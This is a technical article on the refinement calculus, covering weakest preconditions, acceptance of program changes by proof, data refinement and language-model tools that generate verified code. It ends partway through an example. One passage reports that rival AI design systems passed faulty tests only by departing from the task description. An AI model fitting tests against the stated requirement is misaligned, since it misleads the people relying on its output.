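# Refinement calculi and provably acceptable changes in program behavior

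## Specifications, open choices and the refinement order

The refinement calculus is a mathematical theory for developing and changing computer programs by proof. It grew out of work on program correctness in the 1970s. Its central notion is refinement: one program refines another if it guarantees everything the other guarantees. A specification formally describes which results are acceptable from which starting states, and it may accept several results from the same state. The theory treats a specification as a program too, even though it may be one that no computer can run.

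A more familiar way to change a program safely is to preserve equivalence, so that the new version computes the same result as the old one for every input. Compilers do this when they make code faster. Refinement is a weaker requirement because it allows results to change where the specification leaves them open. The programmer has to prove only that the new result is still acceptable under the specification.

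A specification for a bicycle courier route finder allows the program to return any route of at most 10 km between a given start and destination. The city has three routes from the harbor to the station: a river road of 8 km, a way through the old town of 9.5 km and a ring road of 14 km. One programmer writes Shortest, which always returns the shortest route, here the river road. Another writes Quiet, which returns the route with the least traffic among those of at most 10 km, here the one through the old town. Both programs satisfy the specification, but they are not equivalent, so no equivalence-preserving rewrite can turn one into the other.

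### Weakest preconditions

A program works on a state, which gives a value to each of the program's variables. A condition such as x ≥ 6 describes the set of states in which it holds. A precondition is a condition on the state before the program runs, and a postcondition is a condition on the state afterwards. *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) defines the weakest precondition wp(S, R), for a program S and a postcondition R, as the set of all starting states from which S is certain to terminate in a state that satisfies R.

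Take the program x := x − 1; x := 2·x on whole numbers, with the postcondition x ≥ 6. The calculation runs backwards through the text. For an assignment, one replaces the variable in the postcondition by the expression on the right-hand side, so the last assignment needs 2·x ≥ 6, which is x ≥ 3. That condition now serves as the postcondition of the first assignment, which needs x − 1 ≥ 3, or x ≥ 4. A run from 4 passes through 3 and ends at 6, while a run from 3 ends at 4 and misses. The general rule for two programs in sequence is

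wp(S; T, R) = wp(S, wp(T, R)).

The condition x ≥ 100 would also guarantee the result, but it excludes 96 starting values that work just as well. The weakest precondition admits every starting value that works. Tony Hoare's earlier logic of programs, which Dijkstra credited as his inspiration, used preconditions that only had to be sufficient, and they guaranteed that any result would be correct but not that the program would terminate. A weakest precondition is both necessary and sufficient, and it guarantees termination. Dijkstra held that anyone who can derive wp(S, R) for every postcondition R knows the meaning of S well enough.

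### Demonic choice

Some programs leave a choice open. The program x := 1 ⊓ x := 2 sets x to 1 or to 2, and its text does not settle which. The symbol ⊓ stands for demonic choice, a choice whose every outcome must be acceptable, as if an opponent made it. Its weakest precondition follows directly from that reading, since both branches have to secure the postcondition:

wp(S ⊓ T, R) = wp(S, R) and wp(T, R).

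Whatever the starting state, the program x := 1 ⊓ x := 2 guarantees that x will be 1 or 2, but it never guarantees which. A user of the program therefore can't rely on any condition narrower than "x is 1 or 2".

The opponent is a device of calculation. Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, trace open choices in computer systems mostly to information hiding. A component may be entirely deterministic inside, but if its designers conceal the details that settle its behavior, it looks arbitrary from outside, and anyone who builds on it has to plan for each possibility. The designers conceal the details on purpose, so that they can change them later. (The same book also treats angelic choice, which a helper makes in favor of reaching the goal.)

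Dijkstra wrote that he felt considerable mental resistance to such programs. He had worked with hardware that did little self-checking, where a program that gave different answers on different runs usually meant a faulty machine. He accepted them because the calculus would have lost its simplicity if it allowed only deterministic programs. One of his examples finds a position k at which a function f, over a finite range of positions, takes its maximum. It goes through the positions j one by one, keeps k if f(j) ≤ f(k) and moves k to j if f(j) ≥ f(k). Either step is allowed when the two values are equal, so if f reaches its maximum at several positions, the program may return any of them. Changing the second test to f(j) > f(k) removes the overlap, and the program then always returns the first maximum. Users who relied only on getting some maximum would not have to change anything.

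### The specification statement

Writing out every alternative with ⊓ is clumsy when there are thousands of acceptable routes. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, a collection of papers from Oxford, use a more compact form, Morgan's specification statement:

w : [pre, post].

Here w, the frame, lists the variables that may change. The rest reads: from a starting state that satisfies pre, terminate in a state that satisfies post, and change nothing outside the frame. The route finder becomes

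Find = r : [some route from a to b is at most 10 km long, r is a route from a to b and length(r) ≤ 10],

with a for the start, b for the destination and r for the answer.

The frame affects which programs satisfy a specification. In Morgan's example, x : [true, x = y] means exactly the same as the assignment x := y. If y were added to the frame, a program could also satisfy the statement by copying x into y, or by setting both variables to some third value. Similarly, if the frame of Find included b, a program could meet the postcondition by overwriting the destination with the start and returning an empty route, which would leave the courier in the harbor.

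A specification statement has a weakest precondition like any other program, and this is what puts specifications and code on one footing. Leaving aside a notational device for referring to initial values, the definition is

wp(w : [pre, post], R) = pre, and for all values of w, post implies R.

Find guarantees a condition R only if some route of at most 10 km exists and every such route satisfies R. Between harbor and station, it therefore guarantees length(r) ≤ 10 but not length(r) ≤ 9, because the 9.5 km old-town route is an acceptable answer.

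### The refinement relation

With weakest preconditions in place the definition of refinement is a single line. S ⊑ T, "S is refined by T", holds when

wp(S, R) implies wp(T, R), for every postcondition R.

For programs whose open choices are all demonic, this amounts to two requirements. T must be certain to terminate from every starting state where S is certain to terminate, and from those states T must allow only results that S allows.

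To see why, suppose that S ⊑ T and take a starting state that S accepts. If R is the condition that is always true, S is certain to terminate and satisfy it, so T is certain to terminate as well. If R is the condition "the final state is one that S could have produced from this starting state", S satisfies it, so T does too, which means that T has no result that S lacks. Conversely, if T terminates wherever S does and adds no result there, then any R that holds for all of S's results holds for all of T's. T may do anything from states that S does not accept.

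A small example from Morgan and colleagues shows both effects. Program P halves x if x is even and divides it by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. If both conditions hold, P may do either, and if neither holds, it fails. Program Q halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by 3, rounding down. From x = 6, P may yield 3 or 2, while Q always yields 3. From x = 7, P fails, while Q yields 2. Although the two behave differently, P ⊑ Q, so Q is an acceptable substitute for P wherever P was good enough.

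The definition covers every postcondition, and nobody could check them one at a time. Morgan proved that one check is enough when the left-hand side is a specification. The refinement w : [pre, post] ⊑ T holds exactly when T, started in any state that satisfies pre, is certain to establish post while leaving the variables outside the frame as they were. Shortest passes because, if a route of at most 10 km exists, the shortest route is also at most 10 km, and the program leaves a and b unchanged. Quiet passes because it chooses only among routes of at most 10 km. A program that sends couriers around the ring road fails for the harbor and the station.

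So Find ⊑ Shortest and Find ⊑ Quiet, but neither Shortest nor Quiet refines the other. From harbor to station, Shortest guarantees that r is the river road and Quiet does not, so Shortest ⊑ Quiet is false. Quiet guarantees that r is the old-town route and Shortest does not, so Quiet ⊑ Shortest is also false. Refinement is a partial order that leaves many pairs of programs unranked, including any two deterministic programs that always terminate but differ on even one input. Switching from Shortest to Quiet is therefore acceptable if the couriers were entitled to rely only on Find, but not if they were entitled to rely on Shortest.

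The same order defines equivalence. If S ⊑ T and T ⊑ S, the two programs have the same weakest precondition for every postcondition, and the calculus treats them as equal. For example, a program that lists all routes and picks the shortest is equal to one that uses a more efficient search, provided both always terminate and settle ties the same way. The second may be a thousand times faster, but weakest preconditions don't account for running time. Back and von Wright leave the question of whether a refinement is also an improvement outside the scope of their book.

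The relation can also be expressed in terms of choice alone. In *Refinement*, an overview of the field, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock note that S ⊑ T holds exactly when S ⊓ T = S. Offering the opponent T as well as S allows no new behavior. For example, adding Quiet to the routes that Find already permits adds no possible answers.

In practice, programmers seldom go back to the definition and instead use laws that have already been proved. One law permits a weaker precondition, so that the program has to work from more starting states. Another permits a stronger postcondition, as long as the new one implies the old wherever the precondition holds. Cavalcanti and colleagues apply both laws to an operation that adds an element to a set and reports "Okay". The original specification covers only elements that are not yet in the set. The refined one behaves the same for those elements but also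 covers elements already in the set, for which it leaves the set unchanged and reports "AlreadyMember".

### Chains of steps and replacement of parts

Refinement is transitive because implication is, so if S ⊑ T and T ⊑ U, then S ⊑ U. A development from an abstract specification to running code can therefore take small steps S₀ ⊑ S₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Sₙ, each with its own short proof, and Sₙ refines S₀ without further proof. For example, a team could start from Find, then consider only routes on paved roads wherever one of at most 10 km exists, and finally settle on an algorithm, with each decision removing some of the choices left open by the one before.

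Monotonicity means that a proof about part of a program need not be redone for every program that contains the part. If F(S) is a larger program containing S, and S ⊑ T, then F(S) ⊑ F(T). Morgan and colleagues prove this for sequences, conditionals and loops. For example, the weakest precondition of the sequence S; U for R is wp(S, wp(U, R)). Since wp(U, R) is itself a condition on states, and S ⊑ T covers every condition, wp(S, wp(U, R)) implies wp(T, wp(U, R)), which is the weakest precondition of T; U for R. If the replaced part comes last, as in U; S, the proof also needs one of the basic properties of weakest preconditions that Dijkstra listed: a program certain to establish a condition is also certain to establish anything that condition implies.

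Suppose a dispatch program calls Find and then works out the travel time in minutes for a courier who rides at 10 km an hour:

Find; t := 6·length(r).

The dispatcher wants to promise delivery within the hour, t ≤ 60. For that to hold after the assignment, length(r) ≤ 10 must hold before it, and Find guarantees this whenever a short enough route exists. This proves the promise for Find and, by monotonicity, for every refinement of Find. The company can therefore install Shortest and later replace it with Quiet without rechecking the dispatch program. The trip from harbor to station takes 48 minutes with Shortest and 57 with Quiet.

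A dispatcher who went by experience might well promise 50 minutes, and the promise would hold as long as Shortest was installed. But it doesn't follow from Find, and it fails once Quiet replaces Shortest. Monotonicity protects what users have proven from the specification, but not expectations they formed by watching one implementation.

It also depends on the language in which the larger program is written. Cavalcanti and colleagues point out that in object-oriented languages, a context that accesses a class's private attributes can fail after a valid refinement of that class, because the refined class need not have the same attributes. The designer of a language for refinement has to exclude such contexts or restrict the law to contexts where it holds.

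### Feasible programs and miracles

A stronger postcondition always gives a refinement, even if no result can satisfy it. Suppose someone tightens Find to routes of at most 9 km and leaves its precondition alone. By the second law, the new specification refines the old one. But if the shortest route between two addresses is 9.5 km, the precondition holds, since a route of at most 10 km exists, yet no value of r satisfies the new postcondition. In the formula for the weakest precondition, "for all r, post implies R" is then true for any R, because post never holds. From this starting state, the specification therefore guarantees every condition, including false, which no state satisfies.

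Dijkstra's Law of the Excluded Miracle requires that wp(S, false) = false for every program S. Morgan and colleagues dropped the law for specifications but kept it as a test of feasibility. A feasible program always produces some result when it terminates. A program that violates the law would, from some initial state, have to terminate in a state that satisfies false, and no such state exists. A specification statement passes the test if, whenever pre holds, some value of the frame variables satisfies post. The extreme infeasible case is [true, false], known as miracle, which refines every program. The opposite extreme in the refinement order is abort, which guarantees nothing and which every program refines.

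Miraculous specifications, which no code can meet, are allowed because they simplify the laws of refinement. The laws need fewer side conditions if the developer does not have to check at each step that the result is still feasible. Morgan compared these specifications to negative numbers, which stand for subtractions with no answer in elementary arithmetic and make the rest of algebra simpler. However, a developer who has tightened a specification too far may not notice for some time. This cannot lead to a wrong program, because whatever refines a miraculous specification is also miraculous, and executable code never is. Instead, the developer gets stuck and has to go back. In the case of the 9 km limit, a stronger precondition, "some route is at most 9 km long", would restore feasibility, but the result would no longer refine Find, because it would not cover couriers whom Find has to serve.

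### Origins

Around 1970, Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth recommended that programmers build a program in steps, from a rough version to a detailed one, and make sure that each step preserves correctness. For all but simple steps, programmers judged this by intuition. Back (1978) set out to replace intuition with proof in his Helsinki thesis, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development*. The revised version, *Correctness preserving program refinements* (Back, 1980), defines refinement as a relation between "descriptions", which include both specifications and programs, and bases its proofs on Dijkstra's weakest preconditions. Ordinary logic was too weak for loops. To state that a loop terminates correctly, one has to say that it does so after no rounds, or one, or two, and so on, often with no upper limit that works for all starting states. Back therefore used a logic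 that permits infinitely long formulas.

He also decided that only total correctness would count, meaning that a program must always terminate with a right result. Back stressed in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* that refinement depends on the criterion of correctness. Under partial correctness, which forbids wrong results but does not require termination, a route finder that ran forever would refine Find, since it would never return a route that was too long.

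According to Back and von Wright, the thesis drew little interest for almost a decade. Then Morris (1987), in *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus*, and Morgan at Oxford independently arrived at the same extension. Back had written a specification as a single condition, but Morris and Morgan used a precondition and a postcondition, which makes miracles expressible. Morgan's group also had a practical motive, because colleagues at Oxford were writing specifications in Z, a notation based on set theory, and needed a way to get from those specifications to code. Morgan and colleagues added specifications to Dijkstra's small programming language, which already had open choice and a precise meaning for every construct, instead of taking the more obvious route of adding programming constructs to Z.

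## Accepting a behavior change by proof

Each time a company wants to replace a program it uses, someone has to decide whether the new version may go live. Refinement supplies a rule for that decision. The program now in use is called the incumbent, and its proposed replacement is called the candidate.

1. Keep the specification S unchanged.
2. For a candidate Q, prove S ⊑ Q.
3. Install Q if the proof is complete and correct. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

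Let P₀ be the first program and Pₙ the program in use after n such decisions, and suppose the company has proved S ⊑ P₀. Then S ⊑ Pₙ for every n, by induction. The case n = 0 is the assumption. Now suppose S ⊑ Pₙ. If the company rejects the next candidate, Pₙ₊₁ is Pₙ, so S ⊑ Pₙ₊₁. If it installs a candidate Q, Pₙ₊₁ is Q, and S ⊑ Q was proved in step 2. By monotonicity, F(S) ⊑ F(Pₙ) for every larger program F that contains the part. The dispatcher who proved the one-hour delivery promise from Find can therefore keep making it after any number of replacements.

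Errors can't build up, because the company checks every candidate against the same S. They could build up if it compared each candidate only with its predecessor. Suppose the company accepted any route finder whose routes were at most 1 km longer than the current one's. Between two addresses connected by many routes, three accepted replacements could lengthen the route from 8 km to 9, 10 and then 11 km, breaking the 10 km limit.

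The induction does not establish Pₙ ⊑ Pₙ₊₁. The company may switch from Shortest to Quiet and back, and switching back needs no new proof because Find ⊑ Shortest is still true.

If the company replaces S with a stricter S′, where S ⊑ S′, everything users proved from S still holds, because every program that refines S′ also refines S by transitivity. The incumbent needs a new proof, though, because it may not refine S′. If the company loosens S instead, users have to recheck every proof that relied on it.

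The rule also assumes that Q is executable code, because miracle would pass step 2 too. It further assumes that the company swaps programs between runs and does not change the form of the stored data.

### Why the incumbent cannot justify a change

A company that has lost its specification might try to prove P ⊑ Q instead, with the incumbent P in the role of S. This would be safe, but for most ordinary programs it permits no change of behavior at all:

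Suppose P is deterministic and always terminates from every starting state, and Q is feasible and has no angelic choice. If P ⊑ Q, then Q = P.

To prove this, take any starting state s, and let p(s) be the one state in which P ends from s. By the definition of refinement, Q guarantees everything that P guarantees from s. It remains to show that Q guarantees nothing more. Suppose Q guaranteed some condition R from s that P does not. Then p(s) does not satisfy R. But P guarantees the condition "the final state is p(s)", so Q does too. Because Q has no angelic choice, it would have to guarantee both conditions together. No state satisfies both, so Q would guarantee false, which a feasible program never does. So P and Q have the same weakest precondition for every R and are therefore equal.

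P is maximal in the refinement order among feasible programs without angelic choice. (Programs that choose at random have a separate maximality result, which needs the probabilistic calculus.) Since Shortest is maximal, a developer who wants to switch to Quiet has to start again from Find.

Each assumption in the theorem matters. Suppose the old route finder crashes whenever the destination is on an island. It guarantees nothing in those cases, so a new version that finds routes to islands and otherwise returns the same routes does refine it. When the incumbent is deterministic, refinement can justify only one kind of behavior change, the repair of crashes and endless loops. Without the feasibility assumption, miracle, which nobody can run, would also refine P.

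Angelic choice, written ⊔, breaks the proof at a less obvious step, the one that combines two conditions. The program x := 1 ⊔ x := 2 guarantees a condition if either branch does, so it guarantees "x is 1" and it guarantees "x is 2", but not both at once. The program refines x := 1 without being equal to it. Ordinary code cannot do this, because it would have to choose a branch according to which condition the user was going to want.

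*Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (Absar, 2026) discusses MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, including many that translate AI models into machine code. One rewrite rule may turn a + b + c into (a + b) + c, and another may turn it into a + (b + c). In some 8-bit number formats, the two give different results. If a format keeps four significant binary digits and rounds ties to the even neighbor, then 16 + 1 rounds back to 16, so (16 + 1) + 1 is 16, while 16 + (1 + 1) is 18. A program that adds from left to right is deterministic and terminates, so by the theorem the reordered program cannot refine it, even if it runs faster. Absar notes that the contract must be weakened first, and MLIR has a flag that does this by permitting either order.

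A company without a specification can write one, S, prove that its current program P₀ refines it (S ⊑ P₀), and apply the rule from then on. But P₀ refines many specifications, from abort, which guarantees nothing, to P₀ itself, which allows only the existing behavior. The code therefore does not determine which S to write, and someone has to decide what users were entitled to.

### Acceptable and better

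Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself, also requires a proof before every change, but of a different theorem. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, and it may rewrite both. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine will collect in the rest of its life. The searcher works systematically through possible proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite if the searcher finds a proof that doing so now yields higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. Leaving the software as it is includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting.

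For the couriers, a Gödel machine could replace Shortest with Quiet only after proving that quieter routes are worth the extra minutes. That proof requires axioms about traffic, accidents and the value of a courier's time, whereas the refinement proof requires only the fact that Quiet chooses among routes of at most 10 km.

The refinement proof is easier because it establishes only that a candidate is acceptable, not that it improves on the incumbent, whose quality plays no part in the proof. For example, suppose the program Longest returns the longest route of at most 10 km that visits no place twice. No courier would want this program, but Find ⊑ Longest has the same short proof as Find ⊑ Shortest. A company could therefore alternate between Shortest and Longest forever without breaking the acceptance rule.

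A Gödel machine has no fixed minimum standard for its behavior beyond what its utility function implies. A rewrite that sends one courier in a thousand around the ring road can still raise expected utility, just as it can raise average accuracy. Under the acceptance rule, however, one such route is enough to reject a candidate.

Both schemes also reject good candidates. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, a limit that follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A company that uses refinement will likewise reject correct programs that it cannot prove correct. But it does not have to prove everything it cares about. Once several candidates have passed, it can choose among them by trial rides, customer surveys or guesswork. The chosen program will still meet the specification, even if a bad choice wastes time or reduces comfort.

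### What an accepted program can still get wrong

The proof guarantees only what S requires, because the proof checker compares the program with nothing else. Find has no clause about stairs, one-way streets or repeated stretches, so a program can satisfy it with a route within 10 km that uses stairs, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and passes the same place three times. In the extreme case where S is abort, every program would pass.

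Mistakes in writing S have the same effect. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, built a chatbot that turns a request in English into a specification and then into a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The user sees only English and the final Python code. In a demonstration, the user asked for a number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but mistyped n−3 as n−4. With the typo, the rule for the fourth term referred to a position before the start of the sequence. The language model made up a value for that term, and the program passed verification. The user noticed the error because the chatbot's English summary mentioned the made-up value.

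Of 164 programming tasks, the prototype reached a verified candidate on 144, but only 127 of those passed all the tests. About half of the other 17 had a wrong algorithm that the verifier had accepted, so their specifications were probably wrong or too weak. The rest mostly failed because the request was ambiguous or the translated code did not fit the native Python tests.

The proof does not cover effects outside the model. Weakest preconditions do not account for running time, so a route finder that takes three days still refines Find. A route finder that sends every address to a competitor also passes if the state has no variable for the network, because the frame protects only variables in the model. Developers can add such effects to the model. For running time, they add a variable that counts steps and bound it in the postcondition. This makes the specification longer and the proof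 harder, and it helps only with effects that someone anticipated.

A program can also meet its specification and still leak a secret. Suppose a variable k records whether a parcel contains cash, and a thief can see which road the courier takes. From harbor to station, Find allows both the river road and the old-town route whatever the value of k, so the road reveals nothing about the parcel. Another program, Telltale, chooses the old-town route if the parcel contains cash and the river road if it does not. Both routes are under 10 km, so Telltale does everything that Find requires for this trip, but the thief can now tell from the route whether the parcel contains cash.

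Security researchers call the lost property noninterference, which means that what an outsider can observe must not depend on the secret. Its loss under a valid refinement is known as the refinement paradox. The loss seems odd because the definition of refinement covers every condition on the final state, but noninterference is a condition on how different runs compare. No single run of Telltale is wrong, and the leak appears only when one compares two runs that differ in both k and the route.

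The problem arises because demonic choice is used in two ways. A developer treats an open choice in Find as permission to settle it in any way, but someone who relies on secrecy reads it as a promise that the outcome will stay unpredictable. Refinement lets the developer settle the choice, so it does not guarantee unpredictability.

One remedy is to deny the route finder access to k, so that the rules of the programming language exclude Telltale even though the postcondition does not. Another is to prove noninterference separately for each candidate, by reasoning about two runs side by side. Step 2 of the acceptance rule can also require this proof, and the induction then covers secrecy too, because every installed program has met the requirement. A third remedy, which Morgan introduced in 2006, is a stricter refinement order that requires an observer to remain at least as ignorant of the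 hidden variables as before.

### Language models as authors of refinement proofs

People had to do refinement by hand for most of its history. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes that labor as a long-standing barrier to using the calculus on large systems. Much industrial software is still built without refinement proofs. MLIR compilers turn abstract operations into concrete ones in steps that resemble a refinement chain, but according to Absar, the proof obligations are contained in C++ code and tests.

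Language models can reduce the manual work by generating programs or proof steps, which a separate checker then accepts or rejects. If the checker is sound, an incorrect program or step only wastes time.

The simplest version checks whole programs. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) gives a language model a fixed contract for a C function: a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the memory that the function may change. This contract is a specification statement in another notation. The model writes ten candidates, and a verification tool uses weakest preconditions to produce formulas for automated provers. If all ten fail, the model receives one that passed the most tests, along with the error messages, and tries again for up to ten rounds. VeCoGen solved 13 of 15 competition problems, all of which had solutions without loops. Loops make verification harder because a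 proof about a loop needs an invariant, a condition that every iteration preserves, and finding one often takes an expert.

Refinement laws divide the work into smaller pieces. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, built LLM4PR, a tool that uses GPT-4. The user supplies a formal precondition and postcondition. The model chooses a refinement law and fills in what the law needs, such as an expression or a loop invariant. The tool then generates the conditions under which the law is valid, and automated provers try to prove them. If the provers fail, the tool sends the model the error and perhaps a counterexample. After repeated failures, the tool returns to the previous specification and prompts the model for a different law.

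The main example is the square root of a number N ≥ 0. The program has to find x and y such that x² ≤ N < y² and y exceeds x by at most e. When asked directly for a square-root program, GPT-4 wrote a search between 0 and N, which fails for N below 1 because the root is larger than N. When prompted about this error, it wrote a version that never stops for N = 5.

In LLM4PR, the model first splits the task into establishing x² ≤ N < y² and then narrowing the gap between x and y. For the first part it proposes x = 0 and y = N + 1, and the provers confirm that 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)², though they would have rejected y = N. For the second part it proposes a loop with x² ≤ N < y² as the invariant. Each round computes the midpoint of x and y, then moves y there if the midpoint's square exceeds N and moves x there otherwise. Each branch gets its own small proof.

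Cai and colleagues tested the tool on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, and on EvalPlus, which has the same tasks with about 80 times as many tests. They could not formalize seven tasks. GPT-4 translated 115 of the other 157 correctly, and people checked all the specifications.

| Method | Tasks | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English description | 164 | 145 | 128 |
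| GPT-4, English and formal specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
| LLM4PR | 157 | 150 | 150 |

LLM4PR's result did not drop under the harder tests, as one would expect of verified code. But most of the gain over plain GPT-4 came from the formal specification alone, which raised the EvalPlus result from 128 to 142 even though there were fewer tasks. Refinement added eight more. The tool also accepts some loops without a proof that they terminate and counts the result as partially correct. Such a program has not been proved to satisfy S ⊑ Q, which requires termination.

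The same seven researchers developed the approach into Refine4LLM and presented it at POPL, a leading programming languages conference, in *Automated program refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2025). Refine4LLM also learns new refinement laws and adds them to the calculus, and they report that it produces more robust code and shortens refinement and verification. The project page, *Refine4LLM*, lists the proof assistant Coq, four automated provers and the model used in the experiments, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that is old by 2026 standards.

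Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) apply the method to circuits in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*. They generate designs at the register-transfer level, which describes what a chip's registers hold after each clock tick. A circuit may run indefinitely, so a condition on its final state is of little use. They therefore extend Morgan's specification statement with a condition that must hold throughout the run and with assumptions about the circuit's environment. Their calculus has 26 core laws, and Dafny checks each application of a law.

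One example computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, held in registers a and b, by repeated subtraction. The greatest common divisor of a and b must stay the same throughout the run. To ensure progress, the model might also require a + b to decrease at every tick. Dafny finds a counterexample at a = b, where no update can decrease the sum and preserve the divisor. The specification is therefore a miracle, meaning that no program can satisfy it, and the tool backtracks. The model then splits the task into the cases a > b, a < b and a = b, and requires a decrease only in the first two.

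Of the 236 problems in the benchmarks, 26 were defective. On the other 210, the refinement tool passed 202 with the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash and 201 with Gemini 4 Argon. With a single request and no refinement, the same models passed 198 and 200. The tool hardly improved the pass rate, and it used at least six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. But it also proved that each design satisfies its formal contract. Tests are a poor substitute for such a proof in this field. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44.2% of generated designs that passed all the tests in one of these benchmarks failed formal verification.

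The defective problems are more revealing. In nine of them, the English description specified one behavior and the tests required another. Rival systems that could run the tests while designing passed between four and eight of the nine, which was possible only by departing from the description. The refinement tool passed none, but it passed six after Li and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to match the faulty tests. In both cases the proofs enforced the contract, whether or not it specified the right behavior.

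Eight other problems were ambiguous. When asked for five varied designs for each, the tool produced at least two that behaved differently, although all satisfied the contract. Shortest and Quiet likewise both satisfy Find but behave differently. An engineer who sees two such designs can decide whether the specification was meant to allow both or needs another clause.

The tool can also reuse recurring sequences of steps, which Li and colleagues packaged into 11 further laws. Each is derived from the core laws, so users don't have to take anything more on trust. With Gemini 4 Argon, the tool solved 224 problems both with and without these laws, but without them it needed 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much Dafny solving time. Li and colleagues regard extracting such laws from finished derivations as a step toward self-improving design systems. An engineer still has to confirm that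 the contract captures the intended requirements.

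## Replacing internal representations: data refinement and simulation

The acceptance rule works only if the stored data keep the same form. Many useful changes alter that form, such as replacing a long list with a running total. The old and new programs then have different variables, so one can't compare their final states directly.

Data refinement is the part of the theory that covers changes to how a program represents its internal data. It replaces abstract variables, which hold the data in a form that people can easily reason about, with concrete variables that suit a computer better. Users don't see either kind of variable, only the results of the operations they call, and the new version may produce only results that the old one allowed.

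### Averaging with a sum and a count

Morgan and colleagues work through a small module that computes averages. A module combines hidden variables with the operations that use them. This one has a single hidden variable b, a bag of real numbers. A bag is like a set, except that it may contain the same number several times. The module has three operations:

- Clear empties the bag.
- Enter(r) adds the number r to the bag.
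- Mean(m) sets m to the average of the numbers in the bag, or reports an error if the bag is empty.

The courier company could use the module for trip times. After trips of 48, 57 and 48 minutes, Mean returns 51. The bag grows with every trip, but the average depends only on the sum s of the numbers and their count n. A coupling invariant is the relation that links an abstract representation to the concrete one that replaces it. Here it is

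s = Σb and n = #b,

where Σb is the sum of the bag and #b is its size. After the three trips, s = 153 and n = 3.

The programmer has to prove one thing about initialization and one thing about each operation. At the start, the concrete variables must represent some bag with which the old module could have started. For an operation P and its replacement P′, with I for the coupling invariant, the obligation is

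(some b satisfies I and wp(P, R)) implies wp(P′, some b satisfies I and R),

for every postcondition R that does not mention s or n. In words, suppose the concrete state represents a bag from which the old operation guarantees R. The new operation must then end in a state that represents a bag for which R holds.

**Initialization.** The old module may start with any bag, so s and n may start with any values that are the sum and size of some bag. If n is at least 1, any s is allowed, because a bag can contain s and n − 1 zeros. If n is 0, the bag is empty and s must be 0. The new module may therefore start with s = 0 and n = 0, but not with s = 1 and n = 0.

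Clear becomes s, n := 0, 0, which represents the empty bag. The old Enter(r) adds r to the bag b. If s = Σb and n = #b beforehand, the bag's sum becomes s + r and its size becomes n + 1, so the assignment s, n := s + r, n + 1 restores the invariant.

By the invariant, n ≠ 0 exactly when the bag is not empty, and s/n then equals Σb/#b. The new operation for reading the mean therefore returns s/n if n ≠ 0 and otherwise reports the same error as the old one.

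These proofs are enough for the module's users, who can only check conditions that don't mention b, s or n. If R is such a condition, "some b satisfies I and R" implies R, so the new operation guarantees R wherever the old one did. Data refinement also carries over to sequences, conditionals and loops, so a program that uses the module keeps its structure, and the version with s and n refines the version with b.

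The condition on the initial state matters. If emptying a bag were slow, a programmer might write a version of Clear that does nothing when the bag is already empty. Its concrete counterpart does nothing when n = 0. If the module started with s = 1 and n = 0, this Clear would leave s at 1, and every later average would be wrong.

Morgan and colleagues prefer to calculate the new operations instead of guessing them and then proving them correct. For a specification statement that may change all the abstract variables b, the rule uses the invariant I to replace pre with "some b satisfies I and pre" and post with "some b satisfies I and post". The result is as general as possible, since every other correct replacement refines it. An invariant that is always false would make all the operations pass, but the calculated initialization would also be false, so no code could implement it.

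The company can also use the invariant to convert stored data, setting s to the sum of the existing bag and n to its size. It can convert s and n back to a bag too. A sum of 153 and a size of 3 do not determine the original three numbers, but any bag with that sum and size, such as 153, 0 and 0, will work, because Mean will return the same values from then on.

The individual trip times are lost, however. Suppose the company later wants an operation Largest that returns the longest trip. The state s = 153, n = 3 represents the bag 48, 48, 57, but it also represents the bag 50, 50, 53. The concrete operation would have to guarantee both 57 and 53 as its answer, which no feasible program without angelic choice can do. Whether a representation is good enough therefore depends on which operations the module offers. (The proofs also treat s as an exact real number. On a machine that rounds after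 each addition, the guarantee would need a tolerance.)

Proving operations one at a time can fail even when the overall change is correct. In another of Morgan's examples, a loop adds up the numbers in a bag. Each round picks any uncounted number x, adds it to the total and puts it into a second bag of counted numbers. The concrete program keeps the numbers in an array a and moves a position n along it, so the counted numbers are the ones before position n. The step that puts x into the second bag should become n := n + 1, but this is correct only if x equals a[n], which cannot be established from that step alone.

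Morgan solves the problem by writing a step that performs n := n + 1 if a[n] = x and is miraculous otherwise. A law of the calculus lets him move the condition backward through the program to the earlier assignment x := a[n]. Moving it past that assignment changes it to a[n] = a[n], which is always true, so he can delete it and keep ordinary code.

### Forward and backward simulation

The proof for the averaging module follows the program forward in time: it begins with linked starting states, and each operation preserves the link. Computer scientists call this method forward simulation. To define it for single runs, let L be a relation between abstract and concrete states, and assume that all operations always terminate. L is a forward simulation if it meets two conditions:

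1. L links every concrete starting state to some abstract starting state.
2. Whenever L links a to c, and a concrete operation can go from c to c′ with some output, the abstract operation can go from a to some a′ with the same output, and L links a′ to c′.

This method cannot prove every correct refinement. *A Single Complete Refinement Rule for Demonic Specifications* (Lermer and Strooper, 2000) gives the example of a module with two operations. The operation `random` chooses an arbitrary integer, stores it and outputs nothing, and `val` returns the stored integer, which is initially 0.

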